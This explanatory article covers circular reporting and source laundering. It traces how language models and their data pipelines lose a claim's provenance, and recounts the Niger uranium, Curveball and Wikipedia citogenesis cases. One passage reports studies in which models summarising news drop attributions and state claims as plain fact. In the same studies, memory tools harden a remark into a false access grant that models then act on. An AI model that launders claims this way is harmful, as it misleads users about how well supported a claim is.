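# Circular reporting and source laundering in language model answers and training data

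## What circular reporting is, and how a claim reaches a language model's answer

Circular reporting is counting one source as several because its claim arrives by several routes. Suppose a water filter company falsely claims in a press release that its new filter removes 99% of the lead in tap water, and three news sites reprint the release. Someone then asks a chatbot whether the filter works, and the answer begins, "Several outlets report that the filter removes 99% of lead." Three outlets did publish the claim, but they all copied it from the company, and none of them tested the filter.

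Intelligence officers and journalists knew about circular reporting long before chatbots. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a training manual for US military analysts, lists it among the pitfalls of judging information and has analysts ask whether each item is first-, second- or third-hand. Before the Iraq war, circular reporting misled several governments' intelligence services about forged papers on uranium from Niger. The problem now also arises in language models, because developers train them on enormous quantities of copied text and the models restate what they take in, often without its source.

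### The terms

A *report* is one document or message that states a claim. The press release and the three articles are all reports. The *origin* is the person, record or observation that the claim first came from, in this example the company. *Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and which reports it passed through.

A *copy* repeats an earlier report without adding newly gathered information. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), a study of duplicated news, distinguishes verbatim reprints, edited copies that have lost a credit or a few lines, and rewrites that give the same content in new words. A *chain* is a group of reports that descend from one another or from the same earlier report. *Independent corroboration* is support from a report whose information somebody gathered separately. For example, a consumer laboratory might check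 a claim about a water filter by buying the filter, running tap water through it and measuring the lead. More reprints of the claim add no independent support, although a reader who counts each one as separate evidence will grow more confident.

Metales and colleagues searched for near-identical text in 200,000 English articles from CC-News, a public archive. The articles covered 2017 to 2019 and came from 6,877 outlets. The software linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. This is a minimum, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and many copies' partners lay outside it. The researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs by kind: 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from titles under one owner, 22 were syndicated material, 8 reproduced a press release and 1 was an aggregator's repost. The other 27 were false matches on shared page text such as login notices.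 The filter company's route is therefore less common, at least among copies close enough in wording for software to catch. Agency stories and shared ownership account for far more, and most of that copying is ordinary, licensed and not deceptive.

Counting copies is a valid way to measure how widely a claim circulated, as *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) points out in a discussion of financial text. But if ten articles carry a company's explanation unchanged, it is a mistake to treat ten as the number of parties who found the explanation to be true.

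*Source laundering* happens when a claim gains credibility because better-trusted outlets repeat it and its weak or hidden origin drops from view. If one of the three news sites cuts the words "the company said", the company's sales pitch becomes the site's own statement. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, uses a narrower definition in its work on Germany, in which a hostile campaign passes false information through intermediaries who distort it, make it seem legitimate and obscure where it began. The cases the centre traced involved an average of 18 actors. Laundering doesn't have to be intentional. CIMA's *Information Laundering and Globalized Media* allows for outlets that take part knowingly or unwittingly, and borrows its terms for the steps from money laundering. In its example, somebody planted a story in a Kuwaiti newspaper (*placement*) and passed it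 through Indian ones (*layering*), and communist members of parliament then used it to call for an official investigation (*integration*).

Laundering can happen without circularity. The journalism institute Poynter (2023) recounts that in 1983 the KGB planted a story in a Soviet-funded New Delhi newspaper claiming that the United States had manufactured HIV at Fort Detrick. The story eventually reached the *CBS Evening News*, where the anchor Dan Rather cited it and added that its source had offered no hard evidence. A viewer who first heard the claim that evening had only one report and could not have counted it twice, but that report now came from a national news programme instead of a subsidised newspaper. The reverse also happens. Ten obscure blogs may each openly credit the filter company by name, and a careless reader may still count them as ten independent sources.

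### The first route: training

A claim can enter a model's answer through *training* or *retrieval*. In training, the developer uses a very large body of text to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In retrieval, the system fetches documents when the user asks a question and places them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

Both routes usually start with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them. Evidence of where a story came from may be lost before the crawler arrives, because newspapers that buy agency stories often cut the dateline and the agency's credit. Under OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, the UN human rights office's guide to evidence from the internet, investigators who save a page for use in court must keep at least its address, its source code and a capture of the full page.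 They should also try to identify the original source, if necessary by tracing the uploader or author. A bulk crawl can save the address and the code, but nobody traces the sources of billions of pages, so when a page is a copy, the crawl records the copy's address rather than the original's.

The developer's software then extracts the article from the menus and advertisements around it. Phrases such as "the regulator stated" attribute a claim to a speaker, and *Arabic Financial NLP* warns that if extraction removes them, a journalist can appear to endorse a company's explanation. In the filter story, losing three words at this stage has the same effect as a sub-editor cutting them.

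Removal of duplicates comes next, and one might expect it to cure circular reporting, since it leaves one document where there were many. The usual method breaks each document into short overlapping runs of characters or words. If A and B are the sets of runs in two documents, their similarity is the number of runs they share divided by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A technique called MinHash estimates this figure from short signatures, so the software does not have to compare every pair in full. The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), for example, uses runs of five characters, treats pairs above 0.8 as near-duplicates, joins these pairs into clusters and keeps one document from each cluster.

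Which copy a pipeline keeps matters a good deal for provenance, but none of the three described here has a rule for keeping the earliest report. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* keeps whichever document the software processed first. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, uses a tool that picks at random by default. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes ranking copies by source priority and document quality, with fixed rules for ties. A ranking that prefers reputable sources could well discard a press release and keep a newspaper's reprint of it, which would complete the laundering by removing the original source.

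Even after a pipeline removes duplicates, the number of copies can still affect training. *Fine PT-PT Web* gives each surviving document a training weight that rises with the size of its cluster of duplicates, with a cap for very large clusters, which tend to be spam or boilerplate. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual collection, also stores the cluster size, and it sets how many times to repeat a document by how often its quality filters reject documents from clusters of that size. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) notes that many pipelines leave some near-duplicates in place, which gives widely copied documents extra weight. It reports that this weight grows much more slowly than the number of copies, often roughly as its logarithm. These practices are reasonable, since developers want a better-performing model and popularity is some guide to quality. But a heavily syndicated story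 may then count for more than a story printed once, while the record of who copied whom is lost. Discarding this information is a choice rather than a technical necessity, since the *Fine PT-PT Web* software can also keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster.

The procedure misses reworded copies. Metales and colleagues told three language models to each rewrite the same 200 articles, keeping every fact, name and number. Their detector, which compares runs of five words and links articles at a similarity of 0.6, caught 92% of reprints with ordinary newsroom trimming but none of the rewrites. A training set screened this way can therefore still contain many versions of the filter company's sentence, each as a separate document.

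Training itself then normally breaks the link to the document. The model predicts the next piece of a text, the training program compares the prediction with what actually follows, and it shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch)

Here the gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. The average covers many documents, and training adds a great many such steps into the same set of numbers. Because the steps are summed together, the finished weights contain no entry that connects the 99% figure to a page. A model can still produce a source's name if that name often appeared beside the claim in the training text, but this is a learned association between words and can be wrong like any other.

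### The second route: retrieval

Retrieval can hide where a claim came from, though it looks safer because the prompt includes the documents and their addresses and the answer can cite them. The system turns the question into a search, a ranking program orders the results, and the model receives the top few. Rankers commonly score each document by how well it fits the question, so three near-identical articles get near-identical scores and may all be included. The press release behind them, on a company website that few people visit, may rank lower and be left out. The model then receives three documents from three different publications, and nothing in the prompt shows that they share a source.

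The answer's citations can all be accurate in this situation. A reader who clicks on each link finds the sentence about lead. But a citation identifies the document that the system fetched, which may be several steps removed from the claim's original source.

Both routes can also affect the same answer. If the chain was already in the training data, the model may produce the 99% figure without retrieval, and the retrieved articles will then seem to confirm it, even though the model's figure and the articles' figure came from the same press release.

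The last step at which a claim can lose its provenance is summarising, and researchers have measured this loss. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three of the cheaper commercial models rewrite about 2,000 news articles, both as summaries and as stories told by an assigned narrator. The two models that had not written a given output then checked it for six kinds of distortion. One, which the researchers call claim laundering, is restating an attributed claim, such as one introduced by "Police said", as plain fact. It was common in both forms but more frequent in the summaries, even though one would expect a summary to stay closer to its source. The judging models disagreed about claim laundering in more than a third of cases, so the results show that it is common but don't establish an exact rate. Larger models may also do better.

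Assistants that keep a memory between conversations also summarise, and the summary later enters the prompt as if it were a record. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two commercial memory tools, mem0 and LangMem, a passing remark that a user named Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both tools rewrote it as a flat statement of her access rights in every trial, while a comparison store that saved the conversation word for word never did. Kwon then tested how different wordings of the claim affected five models that had to grant or refuse requests from Alice, who actually had only viewer rights. With the bare false statement, the models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Adding "a user states" made almost no difference to four of them and lowered the fifth to 47%. Adding "probably" brought every model down to 40% or less, and two of them to zero. These are small, hand-built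 scenarios, but they suggest that dropping a hedge can do more damage than dropping an attribution, so a summary that keeps "according to the company" but omits "has not yet been tested" may still mislead badly.

### Hallucination, plain error and model collapse

Three other failures also put false statements into answers. One is *hallucination*, in which the model invents the claim. Park and colleagues score this separately from claim laundering. They count a fact as an invented addition if the source article never contained it, and as claim laundering if the article contained it but the attribution to its speaker was dropped. The filter answer is not a hallucination, because the sentence about lead is in all three articles. But a hallucination can start a chain of repeated claims if somebody pastes it into a blog post and a second site repeats it. This chain is like any other, except that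 it didn't begin with a person, record or observation. A later model may then retrieve both pages and find that they agree.

*Plain error* can occur without a language model. A reporter may misread 9% as 99%, and the chain then starts from that article. Errors can also enter later in the chain. The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-22.9*, a 2012 manual on open-source intelligence, cautions that secondary sources such as newspapers and databases can add, delete, modify or filter information, intentionally or not. A copyist who drops "up to" from "up to 99%" has in effect made a new claim, which will appear in every copy of that version but not in copies of the original release. Circular reporting can occur even when the text contains no mistake and the claim is true. If the filter really did remove 99% of lead, three reprints of that claim would still count as one source.

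*Model collapse* is the loss of quality that can follow when developers train successive models on the output of earlier ones. Rare material disappears first, and the output becomes narrower and less accurate. This affects the whole range of what a model produces and takes repeated rounds of training. Circular reporting concerns the support for a single claim, and it can happen in one afternoon with one model, three retrieved pages and no retraining. Both can involve machine-written text that returns to the web, where crawlers collect it. A degraded model can start a chain of circular reporting as soon as someone publishes one of its false statements. A chain can also run through several generations of models without any collapse, if each one reproduces the filter company's sentence perfectly.

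## Cases from intelligence and Wikipedia: one source counted as several

The best-documented cases of one source being counted as several come from the run-up to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. American and British investigators later read the cables, drafts and emails behind the claims that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger and that it was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. They also questioned the people who had handled the claims, so readers can trace each one from one person to the next. Readers can trace claims on Wikipedia in a similar way because it keeps the old versions of its pages and the time of every edit.

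### Uranium from Niger

On 15 October 2001 the CIA's Directorate of Operations, the branch that collects secret information, circulated a report from Italy's military intelligence agency, SISMI, that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. Censors removed SISMI's name from the fullest public account, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Analysts at the CIA and two other agencies thought such a deal was possible. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, considered the report highly suspect because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines. The CIA was careful at first, telling senior officials on 18 October that no other source corroborated the claim.

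SISMI supplied two more reports, which the CIA circulated on 5 February and 25 March 2002. The February report contained the purported verbatim text of an agreement to sell 500 tons a year, and the new detail impressed analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). None of the three reports named SISMI, and the CIA did not know how SISMI had obtained the information. The CIA did not conclude until 2003 that the reporting rested on forged papers, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report from a presidential inquiry led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. The three reports had one origin, and the detail that impressed analysts in the second was also forged.

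Information about the story's origin was lost at this first handover. Analysts in Washington had a description and a transcript but not the papers themselves, so they could judge only whether the story was plausible.

Other information then seemed to support the uranium claim. Reporting from 1999 had mentioned that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, Wissam al-Zahawi, was planning to visit Niger, and the Italian material mentioned the visit too. The visit was real, but a forger who had heard of it could have invented a uranium deal to go with it, so the match didn't confirm the trip's purpose.

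In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to ask his contacts in Niger about the alleged uranium contract with Iraq. He came back believing the allegation was unfounded. He also reported that a former prime minister, Ibrahim Mayaki, had met an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 and had taken its talk of "expanding commercial relations" as a hint about uranium. Mayaki knew of no contract and, by Wilson's account, steered the conversation away from trade. The CIA officer who graded Wilson's information thought it gave some confirmation to the Italian reporting, while an INR analyst thought it supported INR's doubts. Unlike SISMI's second and third reports, this was newly gathered information from a separate person, but it had very little to do with the alleged contract.

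The clearest circular step came from France. On 22 November 2002, a French foreign ministry official told American diplomats that France had information on an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it, so a second government appeared to support the claim. On 4 March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the US government learned that the French had based their assessment on the same forged papers.

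The CIA did once ask a foreign service whether its information had come from another country's service, which is the question that exposes this kind of error. It sent the question, among others, in a cable on 3 February 2003 to a service that had reported on a 1999 uranium deal. The service replied that the information was of "national origin". Censors removed the service's name, so an outsider cannot tell whether it was the French one or whether the answer was right. In any case, a service can vouch for its independence only as far as it knows where its own sources got their information.

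By then the US had had the papers for almost four months. On 9 October 2002 a journalist from the Italian magazine *Panorama*, who had got them from a man who wanted 15,000 euros, took copies to the US embassy in Rome and asked for help authenticating them. The embassy sent them to Washington, where an INR analyst noticed an odd-looking stamp. The same stamp was on a companion paper about a military campaign that Niger's embassy in Rome was supposedly organising, in which Iraq, Iran and others would jointly fight the major powers. The analyst found this completely implausible and became suspicious of all the papers.

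INR handed out copies of the papers at a meeting of several agencies on 16 October. A CIA representative apparently took a set back to the office and filed it in a vault, where investigators later found it. The CIA's analysts did not ask for copies because they thought they already had the text word for word in the Italian reports. They were largely right, but that was the best reason to examine the papers, since any flaw in the shared text would also be a flaw in the reports. The analysts obtained copies on 16 January 2003, after INR's analyst had emailed colleagues that the agreement was probably a hoax.

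The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment for policymakers, included the uranium claim and INR's view that it was "highly dubious". During a late change of layout, staff accidentally moved INR's objection into an annex on aluminium tubes, some 60 pages away from the claim. The drafters had left uranium out of the estimate's key judgments because they did not think their case depended on it, but the uranium claim played a larger part in the public argument for war.

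In early October 2002 the CIA persuaded the White House to cut the uranium claim from a presidential speech, partly because it considered the evidence weak. It also said that the British, who had published a similar claim in September, had exaggerated. On 28 January 2003 President Bush attributed the claim to the British government in his State of the Union address. A CIA official and a White House official had agreed that the British paper was better to cite because it was already public. Neither remembered discussing whether the claim was credible. Listeners therefore heard the claim on an allied government's authority, without the CIA's earlier reservations about that government's evidence.

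The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, received copies of the papers on 4 February and told American diplomats on 3 March that they were forgeries. Four days later, in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, it told the Security Council that they were "not authentic". Its inspectors had compared the papers' form, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. CNN (2003) reported that one letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years.

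Some of this could have been checked much earlier. The papers dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, one of the Italian reports contained the same mistake, and the three reports also put two junior officials in posts they did not hold. By March 2002, checking these details against a calendar and a staff list could have given the CIA a reason to demand the original papers, though it would not have proved forgery. The agency recalled the three reports in April 2003. On 17 June it told its director that it no longer had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

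### The British claim

A British inquiry disagreed, at least about Britain's own evidence. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review after its chairman, found the government's claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "well-founded". Everyone accepted that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999. Several sources had told British intelligence that the visit was about uranium, which was credible because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. Separate intelligence described an approach to the Democratic Republic of Congo. The government had claimed only that Iraq sought uranium, not that it bought any. The committee also reasoned that the forged papers could not undermine Britain's assessment, because Britain did not have them when it made the assessment.

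The last step is weaker than it looks because the CIA also lacked the papers when it received three reports based on them. Whether Britain's evidence was independent depends on where its sources got their information. The committee could examine the intelligence, but it published nothing that would let a reader trace those sources. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told Parliament in 2003 that the separate evidence came from a foreign government, which had briefed the IAEA on it. An IAEA spokesman wrote in May 2004 that the agency had received no information that appeared to be based on anything other than the forgeries.

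The IAEA also told the committee that it had interviewed al-Zahawi, who said he made the trip to deliver an invitation to Niger's president. The IAEA found him believable but conceded that it could not prove Iraq had never sought uranium. The committee may have been right that Britain had several independent sources, but outsiders cannot count them from the published evidence.

### Curveball

Curveball was the American codename for an Iraqi chemical engineer who said his country was making biological weapons in mobile plants. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which the Los Angeles Times identified as Germany's in *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The Germans passed their notes to the DIA's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports from this one man to the other American intelligence agencies between January 2000 and September 2001.

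American estimates had held until then that Iraq could have biological weapons. The October 2002 estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq had them, and the WMD Commission attributed the change largely to Curveball. The drafters credited the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. There were three others, and each had supplied a single report:

- An asylum seeker reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities. He took this back in October 2003, but the DIA never recalled or corrected his report.
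- A man whom the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group, had brought to the DIA claimed that Iraq decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories.
- A fourth source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The public version of the commission's study gives few other details about him.

The INC's man was the one about whom a warning failed to travel. Soon after his first interview in February 2002, the CIA and a foreign service judged that he was making things up, and in May the DIA's human intelligence service issued a notice to that effect. But it did not recall the report itself. Anyone who found the report without having seen the notice had no reason to distrust it, and by July analysts were using it again. It contributed to the October estimate and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. Nobody told Powell that one of his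 sources was a known fabricator. A recall in May 2002 would have prevented this, and the commission blamed the lack of any uniform requirement to issue one. (American agencies rewrote their sourcing rules after Iraq.)

The commission reported that post-war investigations had found no connection between Curveball and the INC, in a passage quoted by The New York Sun in *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*. If the INC had coached Curveball as well, two of the four sources would have had a single origin. In the French case, two governments relied on the same papers, but here several people seem to have told similar false stories separately. How they came to do so is unclear. The idea was already in circulation, since UN inspectors had noted in January 1999 that Iraq had once considered mobile production, and people who have heard the same rumour can give matching accounts without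 having seen anything themselves.

Curveball's reports reached more than one government. The commission mentions a second foreign service that was receiving them, and the Committee of Privy Counsellors describes British assessments from April 2000 onwards that relied on a new source for the same story of mobile production. That source's reports came through another country's service, and although the committee does not name him, he was very probably Curveball. Defenders of the American agencies argued after the war that other major services had also believed in Iraq's weapons. On mobile laboratories, that agreement may add little evidence, because the services were to some extent relying on the same source.

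After the invasion, in the spring of 2003, coalition troops found two trailers that a CIA assessment that May presented as probable mobile weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs and identified components like those he had described. The trailers seemed to confirm his story, but his account was part of the reason for thinking they were weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the post-war search for weapons, concluded that they were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

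Nobody had properly checked the source. The DIA's collectors saw their job as passing on his information and left it to the analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts had no access to him, so they checked whether his account was technically sound and fitted what they already believed, and found that it did both. The word "credible" in the October estimate apparently meant only that his account had passed these checks, although an ordinary reader would take it as a judgment of the man.

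Warnings about Curveball appeared well before the CIA withdrew his reporting in May 2004. An American who met him in May 2000 noted that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had told the Americans that he spoke none. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that his trailers supposedly took, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. In April 2002 the second foreign service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but that it still inclined to believe much of what he said. According to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service that handled Curveball told the chief over lunch that autumn that Curveball might be inventing his story.

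The drafters obscured Curveball's part in the evidence by writing of multiple sources. A table of reports per informant would have shown about 100 from Curveball and one from each of the other three, with a fabrication notice against one of those three. It would have shown how much depended on Curveball, though not that he was lying, and might have made the missing interview look more urgent.

The commission saw the same effect in the President's Daily Brief, the short articles that the president receives each morning. Frequent articles on one topic gave the impression of mounting confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

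### Wikipedia

In Wikipedia's simpler version of the loop, someone adds an unsourced statement, a journalist copies it without mentioning Wikipedia, and an editor then cites the article as proof. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this *citogenesis* in 2011. In July 2008 an American student added a name he had made up, "Brazilian aardvark", to the page on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. On 21 June 2010 the *Independent*, the *Daily Express*, *Metro* and the *Daily Telegraph* all used the name in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. Wikipedia's page later cited the *Telegraph*. Books from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge also used the name.

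A similar loop involved the British comedian Dave Gorman in 2014. An anonymous Wikipedia editor wrote that he had taken a career break for a sponsored hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When somebody questioned this, another editor cited an article that the *Northern Echo*, a regional newspaper, had published after the claim appeared on Wikipedia. Gorman denied the story on his television show in 2016.

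In both cases the origin was lost when a journalist took a claim from Wikipedia without crediting it. Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids editors to cite Wikipedia itself, websites that mirror it, or publications that rely on it for the statement in question. The rule is sound but hard to apply, since an editor reading the *Northern Echo* cannot tell where its reporter got the claim about the hitchhike. Editors can, however, compare dates. If the statement was on Wikipedia before the article came out, the article may be a copy, and the editor should look for an older source. No older source existed for the Brazilian aardvark, but anyone could have checked the hitchhiking claim by asking Gorman.

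Confirming a fact with primary sources is not always enough to correct an error on Wikipedia. In 2009 an editor gave the release year of the Casio F-91W watch as 1991, and a 2011 BBC article repeated the error. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989 as the correct year, but the error was hard to remove because Wikipedia prefers published secondary sources and normally treats the BBC as a reliable one. The correct year returned only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, covered the mistake in 2019 and gave editors an article to cite. The sourcing rule was meant to keep out unsupported claims, but it protected this one because it was based on the outlet's reliability and not on where the outlet got the date.

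### Why these cases give no rate

Inquiries like these are good evidence of how circular reporting happens, because the investigators could date each handover, compare the text of a report with the document it was based on and ask people what they had known at the time. It is hard to judge from these inquiries how often circular reporting happens, because they begin only after somebody has noticed a failure. If troops had found germ laboratories on trucks, few people would have gone back to ask how many of the reports came from one man.

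The choice of cases can also make the agencies look more successful than they are. The Committee of Privy Counsellors looked at four other subjects, including Libya's weapons programmes and the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan, and judged all four to be more or less intelligence successes. It acknowledged that this was partly inevitable, because it had chosen cases it could discuss, and it could discuss them because intelligence had helped to expose the activity.

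Estimating how often circular reporting happens would require a random sample of claims, including true ones, with each traced back as far as the records go. Only the agencies could do this for secret intelligence, but anyone could do it for Wikipedia by picking cited sentences at random and checking which were written before the articles they cite. This would identify only possible cases, because a journalist who writes after an edit may still have found the fact independently.

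## How intelligence services grade and cite sources, and how well the grades work

Intelligence services have two routine defences against counting one source several times. An officer grades each incoming report, and an analyst who later uses the report in an assessment cites it so that readers can find it. Both depend on somebody knowing where the information came from.

### The Admiralty Code

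The best-known grading system is the Admiralty Code, also called the NATO system, which British naval intelligence devised around the time of the Second World War. Each grade combines a letter for source reliability, which rates whoever supplied the report, with a number for information credibility, which rates the claim itself. Wording differs slightly between manuals, and the meanings below follow the US Army's 2006 manual for human intelligence collectors, as presented in the Wikipedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*.

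| Letter | Source reliability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | No doubts about the source, who has always been reliable |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; mostly valid information so far |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubts; has given valid information before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Serious doubts; has given valid information before |
| E | Unreliable | Not trustworthy or competent; has given invalid information before |
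| F | Cannot be judged | Too little information to grade the source |

| Number | Information credibility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Logical, fits other information, and independent sources confirm it |
| 2 | Probably true | Logical and fits other information, but unconfirmed |
| 3 | Possibly true | Reasonably logical, agrees with some other information, unconfirmed |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Possible but not logical; no other information on the subject |
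| 5 | Improbable | Not logical, and other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for assessing the claim |

F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for judging, not that the source or the report is bad. An honest informant whom nobody has used before gets an F. Graders are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately, so a report can get an A5 if a trusted source says something that all other information contradicts, or an E1 if several other people confirm what a known liar says.

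Only the top credibility grade, a 1, requires confirmation, and the army's wording requires the confirming sources to be independent. Under NATO's looser 2003 standard, as quoted by Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), information received a 1 if it came from a different source than the existing information on the subject. A second newspaper's reprint of an agency story could qualify. Even under the army's wording, a grader with reports from two organisations often cannot tell whether they share an origin, so an undetected copy raises the grade.

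Suppose a port clerk tells an officer that a freighter unloaded missile parts. The officer grades the report B2 because the clerk has mostly been right before, the ship's movements fit the story and nobody else has reported the cargo. A week later, an allied service with an excellent record reports the same cargo. The two reports seem to confirm each other, so the officer raises the clerk's to B1 and grades the ally's A1. The officer then learns from the ally that its report also came from the clerk, who had sold the story to both services.

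The clerk's report goes back to B2, and the ally's report also loses its 1. The ally's A was misleading because it applied to the service that passed the story on rather than the clerk who told it. Nobody had learned anything new about the ship between the first grade and the second.

In an experiment reported in Samet (1975), *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, US Army intelligence officers on average gave a B2 report an 81% chance of being true and a B1 report 92%. The clerk's second sale would therefore have cut their doubt from 19% to 8%. A false confirmation that turned a weaker report from a C3 into a C1 would have had a larger effect, raising their estimate from 60% to 87%.

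Copies can also affect grades of 2 and 3. These depend on how well a claim fits other information, some of which may come from the same chain of reports. Curveball's account of mobile laboratories passed a similar test because it fitted what analysts already believed.

### The American citation rules

After the intelligence failures over Iraq, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, set common rules for citing sources. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The first version dates from October 2007 and the current one from January 2015. In July 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still included it, and the Federation of American Scientists' list of public directives, which has the same title, showed no later version.

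The directive covers finished assessments, not the raw reports that officers grade. It requires, or at least encourages, three kinds of information about sources.

Analysts must add a *source reference citation*, a numbered endnote, whenever the text cites a source directly or a particular judgment depends on one. The note identifies the originator, the document and its date, with enough detail for a reader to retrieve it. It should point to "the most original source" that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis. In the port example, an analyst who knew about the clerk should cite the clerk's report rather than the ally's version. This rule is the directive's most direct protection against circular reporting, but an analyst can trace information only as far back as the records go.

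A *source descriptor* briefly describes a single source's strengths and weaknesses. It may cover the source's access, motives, expertise and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance of deception. For secret and diplomatic sources, analysts must take the descriptor from the original document and explain any substantial change. This stops an analyst from quietly improving a source's reputation. But if the collector left out that an ally's report came from a port clerk, the descriptor will leave it out too.

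A *source summary statement* evaluates the sources behind an assessment as a group. It should explain their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the main judgments, and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". An analyst can use it to disclose that four reports came from one man. The directive requires the endnotes but only "strongly encourages" these statements.

The directive's definition of a source may also mislead readers. A source can be a person, a document, a passage, a tweet or a web page. This works for endnotes, since analysts have to cite whatever they actually used. But a press release and three reprints of it count as four sources, so a reader who counts endnotes will overestimate the support for the claim.

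Agencies must remove sourcing information before they release an assessment to the public, so the notes don't help outsiders work out how many separate origins a claim has. In an emergency, an agency may issue an assessment without full sourcing, as long as it reissues a complete version within 30 days.

### Public information and AI tools

Standard 206-01 supplements the directive with rules on citing public information, commercial data and *open-source intelligence*, which analysts produce from openly available material. ODNI first issued it in 2017 and signed a revised version on 2 December 2024. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's open-source executive, called the revision the first of several necessary updates. As of July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists listed no later version.

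Federal News Network reported that the revised standard covers services that use AI, and the trade publication MeriTalk specifically mentions generative AI tools. According to Pangea Research, which writes about open-source intelligence, the older directives gave no instructions for citing social media posts, recording an analyst's use of AI, or handling data that a commercial provider had collected and resold. Resold data needs care because an analyst may find both a public post and a data broker's copy of it and count them as separate evidence.

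Babel Street, a company that sells data-analysis software, reports that the standard requires a source descriptor for each source. It has also published a sample citation for AI-generated material that records the platform and the prompt. From this citation, a later reader can tell that a model produced the text, which could otherwise pass for an analyst's own research. However, the citation does not identify the document from which the model learned the claim, and the same prompt may produce a different answer the next day. An analyst who wants to satisfy the rule about the most original source therefore has to treat the model's answer as a lead and find the document behind it.

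### Whether people keep the two scales apart

Graders rarely give a source a good letter and its claim a bad number, or the reverse. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), as summarised by Samet, examined short field reports from a US Army exercise. The six matching pairs (A1, B2 and so on to F6) made up 87% of the ratings, and B2 alone made up 74%.

These figures don't prove that graders copied the number from the letter. Most routine reports may be plausible, unconfirmed and from a good source, which makes B2 the correct grade. But a grade shared by three-quarters of the reports does little to help a reader choose between them. The researchers Irwin and Mandel suggested in 2019 that B2 is also a comfortable choice for graders, because it presents the information as valuable without sounding overconfident.

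Training may not solve the problem. Baker and Mace later asked officers on an intelligence course to grade reports and compared their grades with the school's model answers. The officers' credibility grades differed from the model answers about half the time, while their reliability grades differed much less often. A flow chart of simple questions meant to guide them to the right grade did not improve the results.

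Samet studied how readers interpret a grade. His 37 participants were army captains near the end of a course for intelligence officers, and 21 of them had used the code before the course. They completed the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet excluded 12 other officers whose answers were incoherent, so the results may overstate how consistent the average user was.

In one task, the officers learned either the letter or the number of a report's grade and estimated how likely each possible value of the other was. Ten of the 37 treated the two as independent, as the army's manual requires. The other 27 expected them to match, so that a C would most likely go with a 3. In a questionnaire afterwards, 24 officers admitted that they could not really make the two judgments independently.

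Samet thought the officers had good reason to connect the scales. If nothing else is known about a claim, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. But this can lead to double counting, even with a single report. If a grader gives a claim a better number because the source is good, a reader who takes confidence from both the letter and the number counts the source's record twice.

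In another task, the officers read two reports, one predicting an attack on camp X and the other an attack on camp Y, and decided which attack was more likely. One report had the better letter and the other the better number, for example A3 against C1. Across 100 such pairs, the officers followed the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. When they estimated probabilities directly, lowering the letter by two grades had about the same effect as lowering the number by one. They gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) a 75% chance of being true, but an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) a 38% chance.

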